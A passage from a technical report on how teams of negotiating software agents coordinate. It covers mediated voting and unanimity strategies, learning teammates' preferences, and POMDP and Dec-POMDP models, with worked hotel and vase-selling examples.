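Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues prove that this always works if members answer truthfully and rank the values of each issue the same way. Choosing the most favourable value requested can't give any member less than it asked for. A member still short of its target at the last issue has already received the best value on every earlier issue it cares about. The best value on the last issue would therefore bring its utility to 1, which is enough to reach any target. However, the offer can exceed some members' targets, as it does for Anna and Ben, and the hotel is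 then less likely to accept.

Members might also ask for more than they need. When all four members of a team did so to the greatest extent tested, failed negotiations rose from 206 to 324 out of 4,800 simulated, and average utility fell from about 0.71 to 0.69. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues conclude that members have little incentive to exaggerate. But they measured the average for the whole team, so one member might still gain while the others lose.

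A seller can't weaken the team's offers by planting its own agents among the buyers, because the mediator always picks the most demanding request. A rival buyer who wants the talks to fail is much more dangerous. With long deadlines, one such infiltrator reduced the team's average utility from 0.71 to 0.24. When only 75% of the members had to accept an offer, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### When members want different things

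The proof fails for an issue such as room type, where one friend may want a single room and another a shared apartment, so that no value is best for everyone. *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to such issues. In its hotel case, everyone wants a low price and a low cancellation fee, but the friends may disagree about meals, room type, payment method, the view and a free extra. These five issues have 4,200 possible combinations of values.

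Before the negotiation, each member gives the mediator a list of the combinations of other issues that they could not accept even with the best price and fee. Suppose price and fee together have a weight of 0.4 for Ben, and his reservation value is 0.5. Any combination of the other issues worth less than 0.1 to him goes on his list. The mediator bans every combination on any member's list. In each round, members propose combinations that are still allowed and choose one by Borda vote. The mediator then sets the price and fee issue by issue, as before. The team still needs a unanimous vote to accept an opponent's offer.

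Every deal therefore gives each member at least their reservation value, but the team's offers may not meet everyone's current target. For example, if the winning combination is worth 0.2 to Ben, the best price and fee can raise his total to only 0.6, even if his target is still 0.8.

The method also requires members to reveal more than the voting strategies do, and it can rule out most of the possible deals. With reservation values of 0.5, it ruled out 24% of combinations for teams whose members had similar preferences and 73% for teams whose members had very different ones. With reservation values of 0.65, it ruled out 91% for the teams with very different preferences, and those teams reached a deal with a tough opponent only 18% of the time.

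### How the strategies compare

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues tested the four original strategies in more detail after an earlier comparison in *Analyzing Intra-Team Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (2011). Teams of four negotiated with a hotel over four issues, and teammates preferred the same direction on each issue. The researchers picked 100 teams with very similar preferences and 100 with very different ones. Each team negotiated four times with each of 12 opponents, giving 4,800 negotiations for each combination of conditions. Short deadlines were 5 to 10 rounds and long ones 30 to 60.

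The table shows results for teams with very different preferences when both sides had long deadlines. The first number is the worst-off member's utility and the second is the team's average. The teams conceded slowly at first, which generally worked best.

| Strategy | Hotel concedes very fast | Hotel concedes slowly | Hotel concedes very slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.38 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.45 | 0.06 / 0.32 |
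| Simple voting | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.43 |
| Borda voting | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.37 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.42 |
| Full unanimity | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.32 / 0.54 |

Full unanimity was clearly best against opponents that conceded slowly, though it took about 31 rounds against such a hotel, compared with 20 for a representative. Borda voting did slightly better against opponents that conceded very quickly. A hotel that makes large concessions on every issue at the start gives the mediator little evidence about which issues matter to it.

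A representative does less harm when members want similar things. When such teams faced a slowly conceding hotel, the worst-off member got 0.48 with a representative and 0.61 with full unanimity, a much smaller gap than in the table.

The strategies did equally badly when the team had a short deadline and the hotel had a long one and conceded very slowly, with the worst-off member averaging at most 0.03 under each. Most of these negotiations failed, and the experimenters counted each failure as zero, although members' reservation values averaged 0.125. The experimenters suggest that a team in this position should look for another opponent. When the hotel conceded a little faster and the members had similar preferences, using a representative was one of the best strategies. It produced 2,695 deals in 4,800 negotiations, compared with 1,925 for full unanimity.

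Having more time than the hotel can also cause problems. When similar teams faced a hotel that conceded very fast and had a short deadline, they reached a deal 95% of the time if they also planned for a short deadline. They did so only 45% of the time if they planned for a long one, because they were still holding out when the hotel left. A team therefore needs to estimate the hotel's deadline, which is private.

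Larger teams did worse. As team size increased from four to eight members, average utility fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and the worst-off member's utility fell from 0.48 to 0.41, excluding the representative strategy. Team size rarely changed which strategy was best, except that full unanimity did worse relative to the other strategies in larger teams when members had very different preferences and the hotel conceded fast.

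### Learning what teammates will accept

In the extended model, members can also learn which combinations of rooms, meals and other terms their teammates are likely to support. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues give each learning member two Bayesian models, one of the opponent and one of the team as a whole. The team model treats combinations that won a Borda vote as acceptable. It treats banned combinations, and those in opponent's offers that the team rejected, as unacceptable. For a combination $X$ with values $x_j$, the probability that it is acceptable is

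$$p(\text{acc} \mid X) = \frac{p(\text{acc})\prod_j p(x_j \mid \text{acc})}{\sum_{h} p(h)\prod_j p(x_j \mid h)}$$

where $h$ is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Suppose a sea view appears in 60% of acceptable examples and 20% of unacceptable ones, and an apartment in 50% and 10%. If both classes are equally likely at first, a combination with both features has a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%.

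The formula assumes that the values of different issues are independent within each class. Additive preferences don't guarantee this, since an acceptable combination with a poor room probably has a good value on at least one other issue.

Learning members propose combinations at random for the first 70% of the time. After that, they mostly take the combinations that could still meet their own target and propose the one with the highest weighted average of the two models' probabilities.

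The tests ran on the negotiation platform Genius. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, describe how they extended it to teams. The table gives the product of the four team members' utilities when negotiating against Agent K, a competition entrant that concedes very little.

| Team | Similar preferences | Average similarity | Very different preferences |
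|---|---|---|---|
| Borda voting | 0.181 | 0.168 | 0.070 |
| Extended model, no learning | 0.259 | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Extended model, all members learning | 0.263 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

Learning helped when members disagreed. For teams with very different preferences, the gain was equivalent to raising each member's utility from about 0.65 to 0.68. Learning made no difference against an opponent that conceded quickly, because those negotiations ended before the members began using their models. Each negotiation was repeated 20 times, but there were only three or four teams at each level of similarity, so it is unclear how well the result would hold for other teams.

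The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of modelling teammates from the benefit of modelling the opponent. Results against two other opponents suggest that the team model mattered more. One was a tit-for-tat agent that showed only about 5 of the 4,200 combinations by the end, and the other conceded only near the deadline. The opponent models were poor in both cases, but learning still improved the team's result when members' preferences differed.

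Two teams can also negotiate with each other. When a team of four travellers negotiated with a team of four hotel managers and nobody learned, half of the 160 negotiations failed. Both teams did better when members of one team learned, and better still when members of both teams learned.

Even the learning members don't plan over beliefs. Their targets depend on time, regardless of what they have learned about the hotel, and they use their models only to choose among combinations that could meet those targets. They explore for a fixed period instead of weighing what a reply might reveal against what they would lose by negotiating for another round. In their paper on unanimous agreements, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues leave the dynamic modelling of teams to future work and mention POMDPs as one possible approach.

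## Extending the decision model from one agent to a team

A POMDP for a single agent assumes that the offer the agent chooses is the offer the opponent receives. A team member can only propose or vote, and the team may send a different offer. If a member proposes a price of 100 and the team asks for 60, the member can't learn from the buyer's acceptance whether the buyer would have accepted 100. To plan, a member has to predict what its teammates will do as well as what the opponent will do.

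Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues make a similar point in their 2013 review of the tasks that negotiation teams face. They list ways for an agent to adapt during a negotiation, including Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian learning and the Gaussian process forecasts described earlier, and observe that these usually model the opponent or the market. A team can still use them, but it also needs methods that learn from how its own members interact.

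The same review divides a team's work into ten tasks. The team recognises a conflict, recruits members, selects an opponent, understands what is at stake, agrees on the issues, ranks the possible protocols, settles on one with the opponent, and decides on an intra-team strategy. Each member then chooses its own strategy, and the tenth task is the negotiation itself. A POMDP like those in earlier sections models the negotiation and takes the results of the other nine tasks as given.

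Two lines of research bring POMDPs closer to teams of this kind. In *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams*, Nair, Tambe and Marsella (2003) used a distributed POMDP to decide which agent should do which job. In one example, some helicopters scout three possible routes through enemy territory and the others carry cargo. Six identical helicopters can be divided among the three scouting groups and the transport group in 84 ways. The best number of transports ranged from three to five, depending on how dangerous each route was. The agents alternate between taking roles and acting in them, with a penalty for switching roles.

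In a negotiating team, one member might bargain while another looks for alternatives. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues think the approach could work for such teams, but they say it's hard to predict how much reward a division of roles will bring when members don't know each other. The model also gives the whole team one reward, so it ignores what individual members want. For example, when friends are choosing a hotel together, one who already likes the current option has little reason to search hard for another, and the others may be unable to tell how hard that friend is looking.

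Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2007) modelled teams of self-interested agents in *Between collaboration and competition*, starting from an application in which software assistants act for individual people. They showed how competition arises among assistants that are supposed to collaborate, but offered only initial thoughts on how to deal with it. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues describe the model as a POMDP with individual rewards, used to find group policies that serve every member as well as possible.

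The right model for a team depends on whether its members have the same goal and whether they can tell each other everything.

| Members' goals | Communication | Model | Finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Free and complete | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| The same | Limited or costly | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| Different | Any | Partially observable stochastic game | Often no plan is best for everyone |

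### One goal and free communication

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, define a team as a group of agents that share one utility function and have no private goals. They prove that if sending messages does not lower the team's utility, it is optimal for every member to report everything it observes. If members replaced a plan in which some stay silent or lie with full, truthful reporting, each could still work out what it would have heard under the original plan and act as it would have then. Full reporting therefore does at least as well, and the extra information may allow the team to do better.

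The team can then plan as if it were one agent. Its action combines the members' actions, and its observation combines their observations. The result is an ordinary POMDP, so solving it is still PSPACE-complete. In a negotiation, this POMDP may be hardly larger than a single agent's, because the team makes only one offer at a time and everyone sees the reply.

Pooling evidence can change a team's offer. Suppose two salespeople from the same company face the buyer from the two-price example, who can pay 100 with probability $p$ and 60 otherwise. They start with $p = 0.05$. Each talks to the buyer separately and notices a sign of wealth that is twice as likely from a buyer who can pay 100. Either of them alone would raise $p$ to 0.095 and ask for 60, because $p$ is still below the threshold of 0.13. If they combine their observations, they raise $p$ to 0.174 and should ask for 100 first, which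 is worth 62 instead of 60.

Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, that members forget nothing, and that they all know the same model of the problem. Language models that work for one company and read the same transcript come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Agents that represent different users usually don't, even if they can exchange messages without penalty, because their users want different things.

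### One goal and limited communication

Members may have to act without consulting each other, for example when they meet different representatives of the opponent at the same time. If they still share one goal, the model is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Like a POMDP, it has a set of states and one reward function, but each member has its own actions and observations. The transitions and the reward depend on the members' combined actions. Each member's policy can use only what that member has observed.

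Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete when the team has two or more members and the number of rounds is fixed. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for PSPACE-complete problems this is only widely believed. An exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

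Their proof uses a puzzle that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two agents must tile a huge square grid so that neighbouring tiles match. Each agent sees one randomly chosen position and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They must name the same tile if their positions are the same, and matching tiles if their positions are adjacent. They can be sure of success only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid in advance. Members of a negotiation team who can't talk to each other face a similar problem, since each one's plan has to fit every situation the others might be in.

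Nair and colleagues give a formula for the number of joint policies. If each of $n$ members has $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ possible observations per round, then over $h$ rounds there are

$$\left(|A|^{\frac{|\Omega|^h-1}{|\Omega|-1}}\right)^n$$

With 3 actions, 2 observations and 3 rounds, a policy must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations. Each member therefore has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies, and three members have about 10 billion joint policies. A fourth round raises the number of joint policies to about $3 \times 10^{21}$.

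The number of policies is only part of the explanation. If the three members pooled their observations, they would have 27 joint actions and 8 joint observations, giving about $10^{104}$ possible plans over three rounds. But a pooled team has a single belief, so it can work backwards from the deadline without listing those plans. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), a Dec-POMDP generally has no such single estimate that sums up the past. Even a member who knows how likely each state is must still predict the actions of teammates who have seen different things.

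Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, include the teammates' remaining plans in each member's belief. Their algorithm builds plans one step at a time, starting from the last step. It repeatedly discards any plan that a member would never need, whatever the state and whatever the others do. The other members then have fewer plans to consider, so they may be able to discard more of their own. When all members share one reward, the algorithm finds an optimal joint plan.

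A test problem with two transmitters sharing a radio channel had only 5 states, with 2 actions and 2 observations for each transmitter. The algorithm completed four steps before running out of memory, one more than a method that listed every plan. After four steps, it had kept only about 1% of the plans that a full list would have contained. But few real negotiations are this small. *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) instead approximates the full problem with a series of smaller games.

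If team members can talk but each message has a cost, they also have to decide when a message is worth sending. Suppose the sign of wealth appears in 60% of conversations with buyers who can pay 100 and in 30% of conversations with other buyers. A salesperson who has seen it thinks there is a 33% chance that the colleague has seen it too. If the colleague has, sharing the information would raise the expected profit by 2, so a message is worth about 0.66. The two can also agree to call only if they have seen the sign, so that each can infer from the other's silence, at no cost, that the other has not seen it.

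### When members want different things

If each team member has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. The players in such a game were separate parties earlier in this report, but they can also be teammates.

Suppose two potters, Dora and Emil, are selling a pair of vases to one buyer, who will pay the same price for each. Dora's vase is finished, but Emil will have to spend 58 to finish his if the buyer agrees. The buyer behaves as in the two-price example and accepts any affordable price. The potters can ask 60 or 100 per vase in each of two rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9. They agree that the buyer has the higher limit with probability 0.1.

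If they ask 60 first, Dora earns 60 and Emil earns 2. If they ask 100 first and 60 after a refusal, their expected profits are

$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 60 = 58.6 \quad \text{for Dora}$$

$$0.1 \times 42 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 5.82 \quad \text{for Emil}$$

| | Ask 60 first | Ask 100, then 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60 | 58.6 |
| Emil | 2 | 5.82 |
| Total | 62 | 64.42 |

Dora wants to ask 60 and Emil wants to ask 100, although they have the same belief about the buyer and neither has made a mistake. A sale at 100 would give each of them an extra 40. But a refusal delays the sale by a round, which costs Dora 6 and Emil only 0.2. Dora should therefore try the higher price only if $p$ is above 0.13, and Emil only if it is above 0.005. Better evidence about the buyer would settle the disagreement only if it moved $p$ outside the range between these two thresholds.

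A single-agent planner would need one reward function, and whose preference prevails would depend on which function is chosen. Both the sum and the product of the two profits favour asking 100 first. Dora could reasonably object to either, since she would earn less than by asking 60. But if Emil paid her 2 in advance, she would expect 60.6 and he would expect 3.82, so both would do better than by asking 60. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues suggest adding an issue of this kind, such as how team members split their costs, when a negotiation is stuck. Compensation is harder when the agents' users don't want to exchange money, or when they disagree about something like the location of a hotel.

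Game theory narrows the options but doesn't settle the dispute. Asking 100 twice would earn Dora only 10 and Emil 4.2, so both can rule it out, but neither of the other two plans is better for both potters. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues note that eliminating inferior strategies usually leaves several possible strategies rather than one, and that choosing among several equilibria is harder when players have different rewards.

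A team could instead look for any plan that leaves every member better off than they would be without a deal. *Competition adds complexity*, by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, describes a similar problem in which each agent needs a positive expected reward. This problem is NEXP-complete, like solving a Dec-POMDP. It becomes NP-complete if the agents may react only to their latest observation, but they can then no longer combine evidence from several rounds. Even if the team finds such a plan, members may not follow it, since each may prefer a different one.

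Goldsmith and Mundhenk also consider two opposing teams, and ask whether one team can guarantee each of its members a positive reward whatever the other team does. They prove that this problem is complete for NEXP<sup>NP</sup>, a class that also allows the computer to consult a solver for NP problems. This guarantee is too demanding for most negotiations, because an opponent can refuse every offer. A team needs to do well against the opponents it is likely to meet, so it still needs an opponent model.

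### What members might hide

Pynadath and Tambe's argument for full reporting fails when members have different goals. Suppose Dora and Emil initially think the probability of the higher limit is 0.2, so both want to ask 100 first. Emil then hears the buyer complain about money, which lowers his estimate to 0.1. If he tells Dora, she will want to ask 60. If he keeps quiet and she agrees to ask 100, he expects to earn 5.82 instead of 2, while her expected profit falls from 60 to 58.6.

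If Dora knows that Emil has spoken to the buyer, she may take his silence as bad news. To judge how much to infer from it, she needs a model of what Emil knows and wants, and perhaps of what he thinks she will infer. An interactive POMDP can represent this with nested beliefs and, as Sonu and Doshi point out, doesn't require agents to have the same rewards or to know each other's initial beliefs. But Dora would then have to model Emil's reasoning as well as the buyer's.

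Members may also lie about their preferences. Suppose Emil's real cost is 25 and a mediator uses the potters' reported costs to choose the plan with the highest total profit. With Emil's real cost, the total is 95 if they ask 60 first and 94.45 if they ask 100 first. But Emil expects 35.85 from asking 100 first and only 35 from asking 60. If he claims that his cost is 35, the mediator will choose to ask 100 first, so Emil gains 0.85 while Dora loses 1.40.

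### A mediator that plans for the team

A mediator could collect every member's evidence, keep one belief about the opponent and solve a POMDP for the whole team. If members share a goal and can report freely, this is the best they can do. If they have different goals, the mediator also needs a rule for weighing their interests and a reason to trust their reports.

A mediator that knows everyone's preferences raises the problems of privacy and exaggeration described earlier. Pooling beliefs is risky too. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues point out that most established methods for merging information from several sources let someone influence the result by giving false information.

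A fee can sometimes make exaggeration unprofitable. If a member's report changes the decision, the mediator could charge that member for the loss the change causes the others. If Emil's cost is 25, he would have to pay 1.40 to gain 0.85, so he has no reason to lie. If his cost is 58, he would pay 1.40 to gain 3.82. But the fee can't go to Dora, because she would then have a reason to overstate her loss. Someone outside the team would have to keep it, so the potters would lose part of what they gain by coordinating.

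In the unanimity strategies of Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues, the mediators need less information but don't plan ahead. To judge an offer by what the reply might reveal, a mediator has to know how much each member would gain from a better offer later, and members may want to keep that private.

### Planning from what everyone knows

A team can also base its plan on the information that all members share, which in a negotiation usually includes every offer and reply. In each round, an imaginary coordinator who knows only this shared information gives every member a rule for using its private information, such as "call your colleague only if you have seen the sign". Every member can work out the coordinator's belief, so they can all calculate the same rules without a real coordinator.

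This turns a Dec-POMDP back into a POMDP whose actions are rules. If a member has 3 actions and its private information can take 4 values, it has $3^4 = 81$ possible rules, so three such members have 531,441 combinations of rules in every round. The approach therefore suits teams whose members have little private information, such as a team that only has to learn which of a few reservation values each member has. It also assumes that members will follow the rules, though Dora might not follow one that costs her money.

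### Training together and negotiating separately

Reinforcement learning can avoid listing all these plans. In centralized training with decentralized execution, a program trains all the members' policies together in simulated negotiations, with access to the opponent's type and everyone's private information. In a real negotiation, each member acts only on what it can observe itself. Members can learn useful habits, such as when to send a message, without anyone specifying them.

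The designer still has to choose the reward. If the program trained Dora's and Emil's agents to maximise their total profit, Dora's agent would learn to support asking 100 first. Dora might then replace it with one that serves her interests. If the program instead trained each agent to maximise its own profit, the result could depend on the details of the training, because the learning problem has no single best solution. Agents that always train together may also develop habits that a new teammate doesn't understand.

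### Making the vote part of the model

Each member could instead plan for itself and treat the team's voting rule as part of its environment. The hidden state then includes the types of its teammates as well as the opponent's type $\theta$. Let $v_i$ be member $i$'s vote, $v_{-i}$ the votes of the others, and $g$ the rule that turns votes into an offer. If $M_j$ gives the probability of each vote by teammate $j$, whose type is $\tau_j$, then the probability of reply $o$ is

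$$\Pr(o \mid \theta,\tau,x,v_i) = \sum_{v_{-i}} M\big(o \mid \theta,x,g(v_i,v_{-i})\big) \prod_{j\ne i} M_j(v_j \mid \tau_j,x)$$

The formula averages over the possible combinations of votes, applying the usual opponent model to the offer each combination would produce. It assumes that teammates vote independently once their types and the visible history $x$ are known. With 4 opponent types and 4 types for each of two teammates, a member must consider 64 combinations of types. A member that sees the votes can also learn about its teammates from them.

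Unlike in the voting strategies described earlier, members can vote for an offer because of what the reply might reveal. Their expected payoffs also depend heavily on the voting rule. If Dora and Emil vote for different prices and toss a coin, Dora expects 59.3 and Emil 3.91. If the team asks 60 unless both vote for 100, it asks 60, as Dora prefers. With three or more proposals, a member may do better by voting for a compromise than for its favourite, so it needs to predict how the others will vote.

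The formula treats teammates' behaviour as fixed, just as a single-agent POMDP treats the opponent's. If every member plans this way, each one's votes depend on the others', and the fixed models may be wrong. None of the works discussed above solves this problem for a complete negotiation. Nair and colleagues assume a shared reward, Paruchuri and colleagues give only a first formalisation of self-interested teams, and the learning members in Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues' experiments follow a concession schedule. A full POMDP treatment would have to combine a hidden opponent type, members' private preferences and the team's decision rule, and then compute or learn a policy for each member.

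### When members come and go

A team's membership can also change during a negotiation. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues give the example of buyers who join a group to get a larger discount, or leave it after finding a deal elsewhere. They expect such changes to be less common among friends or within an organisation than among strangers. Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2002) studied the related problem of how a team should reorganise when a member fails or a new task arrives.

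A modeller can represent changes in team membership by adding the current membership to the state. Five potential members can form 31 non-empty teams. The transition function must then include the probability that each member will join or leave. If members leave for reasons unrelated to the negotiation, such as a technical failure, a modeller may be able to estimate this probability from past cases. If they leave because they dislike the team's plans, the probability depends on the policy that the model is supposed to find.

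Suppose someone else offers to buy Emil's vase before the first round, at a price that would earn him 3, and he has to answer immediately. If he expects the team to ask 60, he will leave, because staying would earn him only 2. If he expects it to ask 100 first, he will stay for an expected 5.82. The original buyer wants both vases or neither, so Dora now does better by agreeing to ask 100 first, which earns her 58.6 instead of nothing. But once Emil has turned down the other offer, she would again prefer to ask 60, so her promise has to be binding.

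The team may also need to change how it makes decisions. *Negotiation Teams in Multiagent Systems* (Sánchez-Anguix, 2011) left methods for reorganising a team during a negotiation to future work. A team might start with a vote and switch to unanimity if it finds that the opponent concedes slowly. In a decision model, switching would be one more action, but members who expect to lose from the new rule could try to block it. The team would therefore need a rule for changing its rules, preferably agreed on before anyone knows who will benefit.
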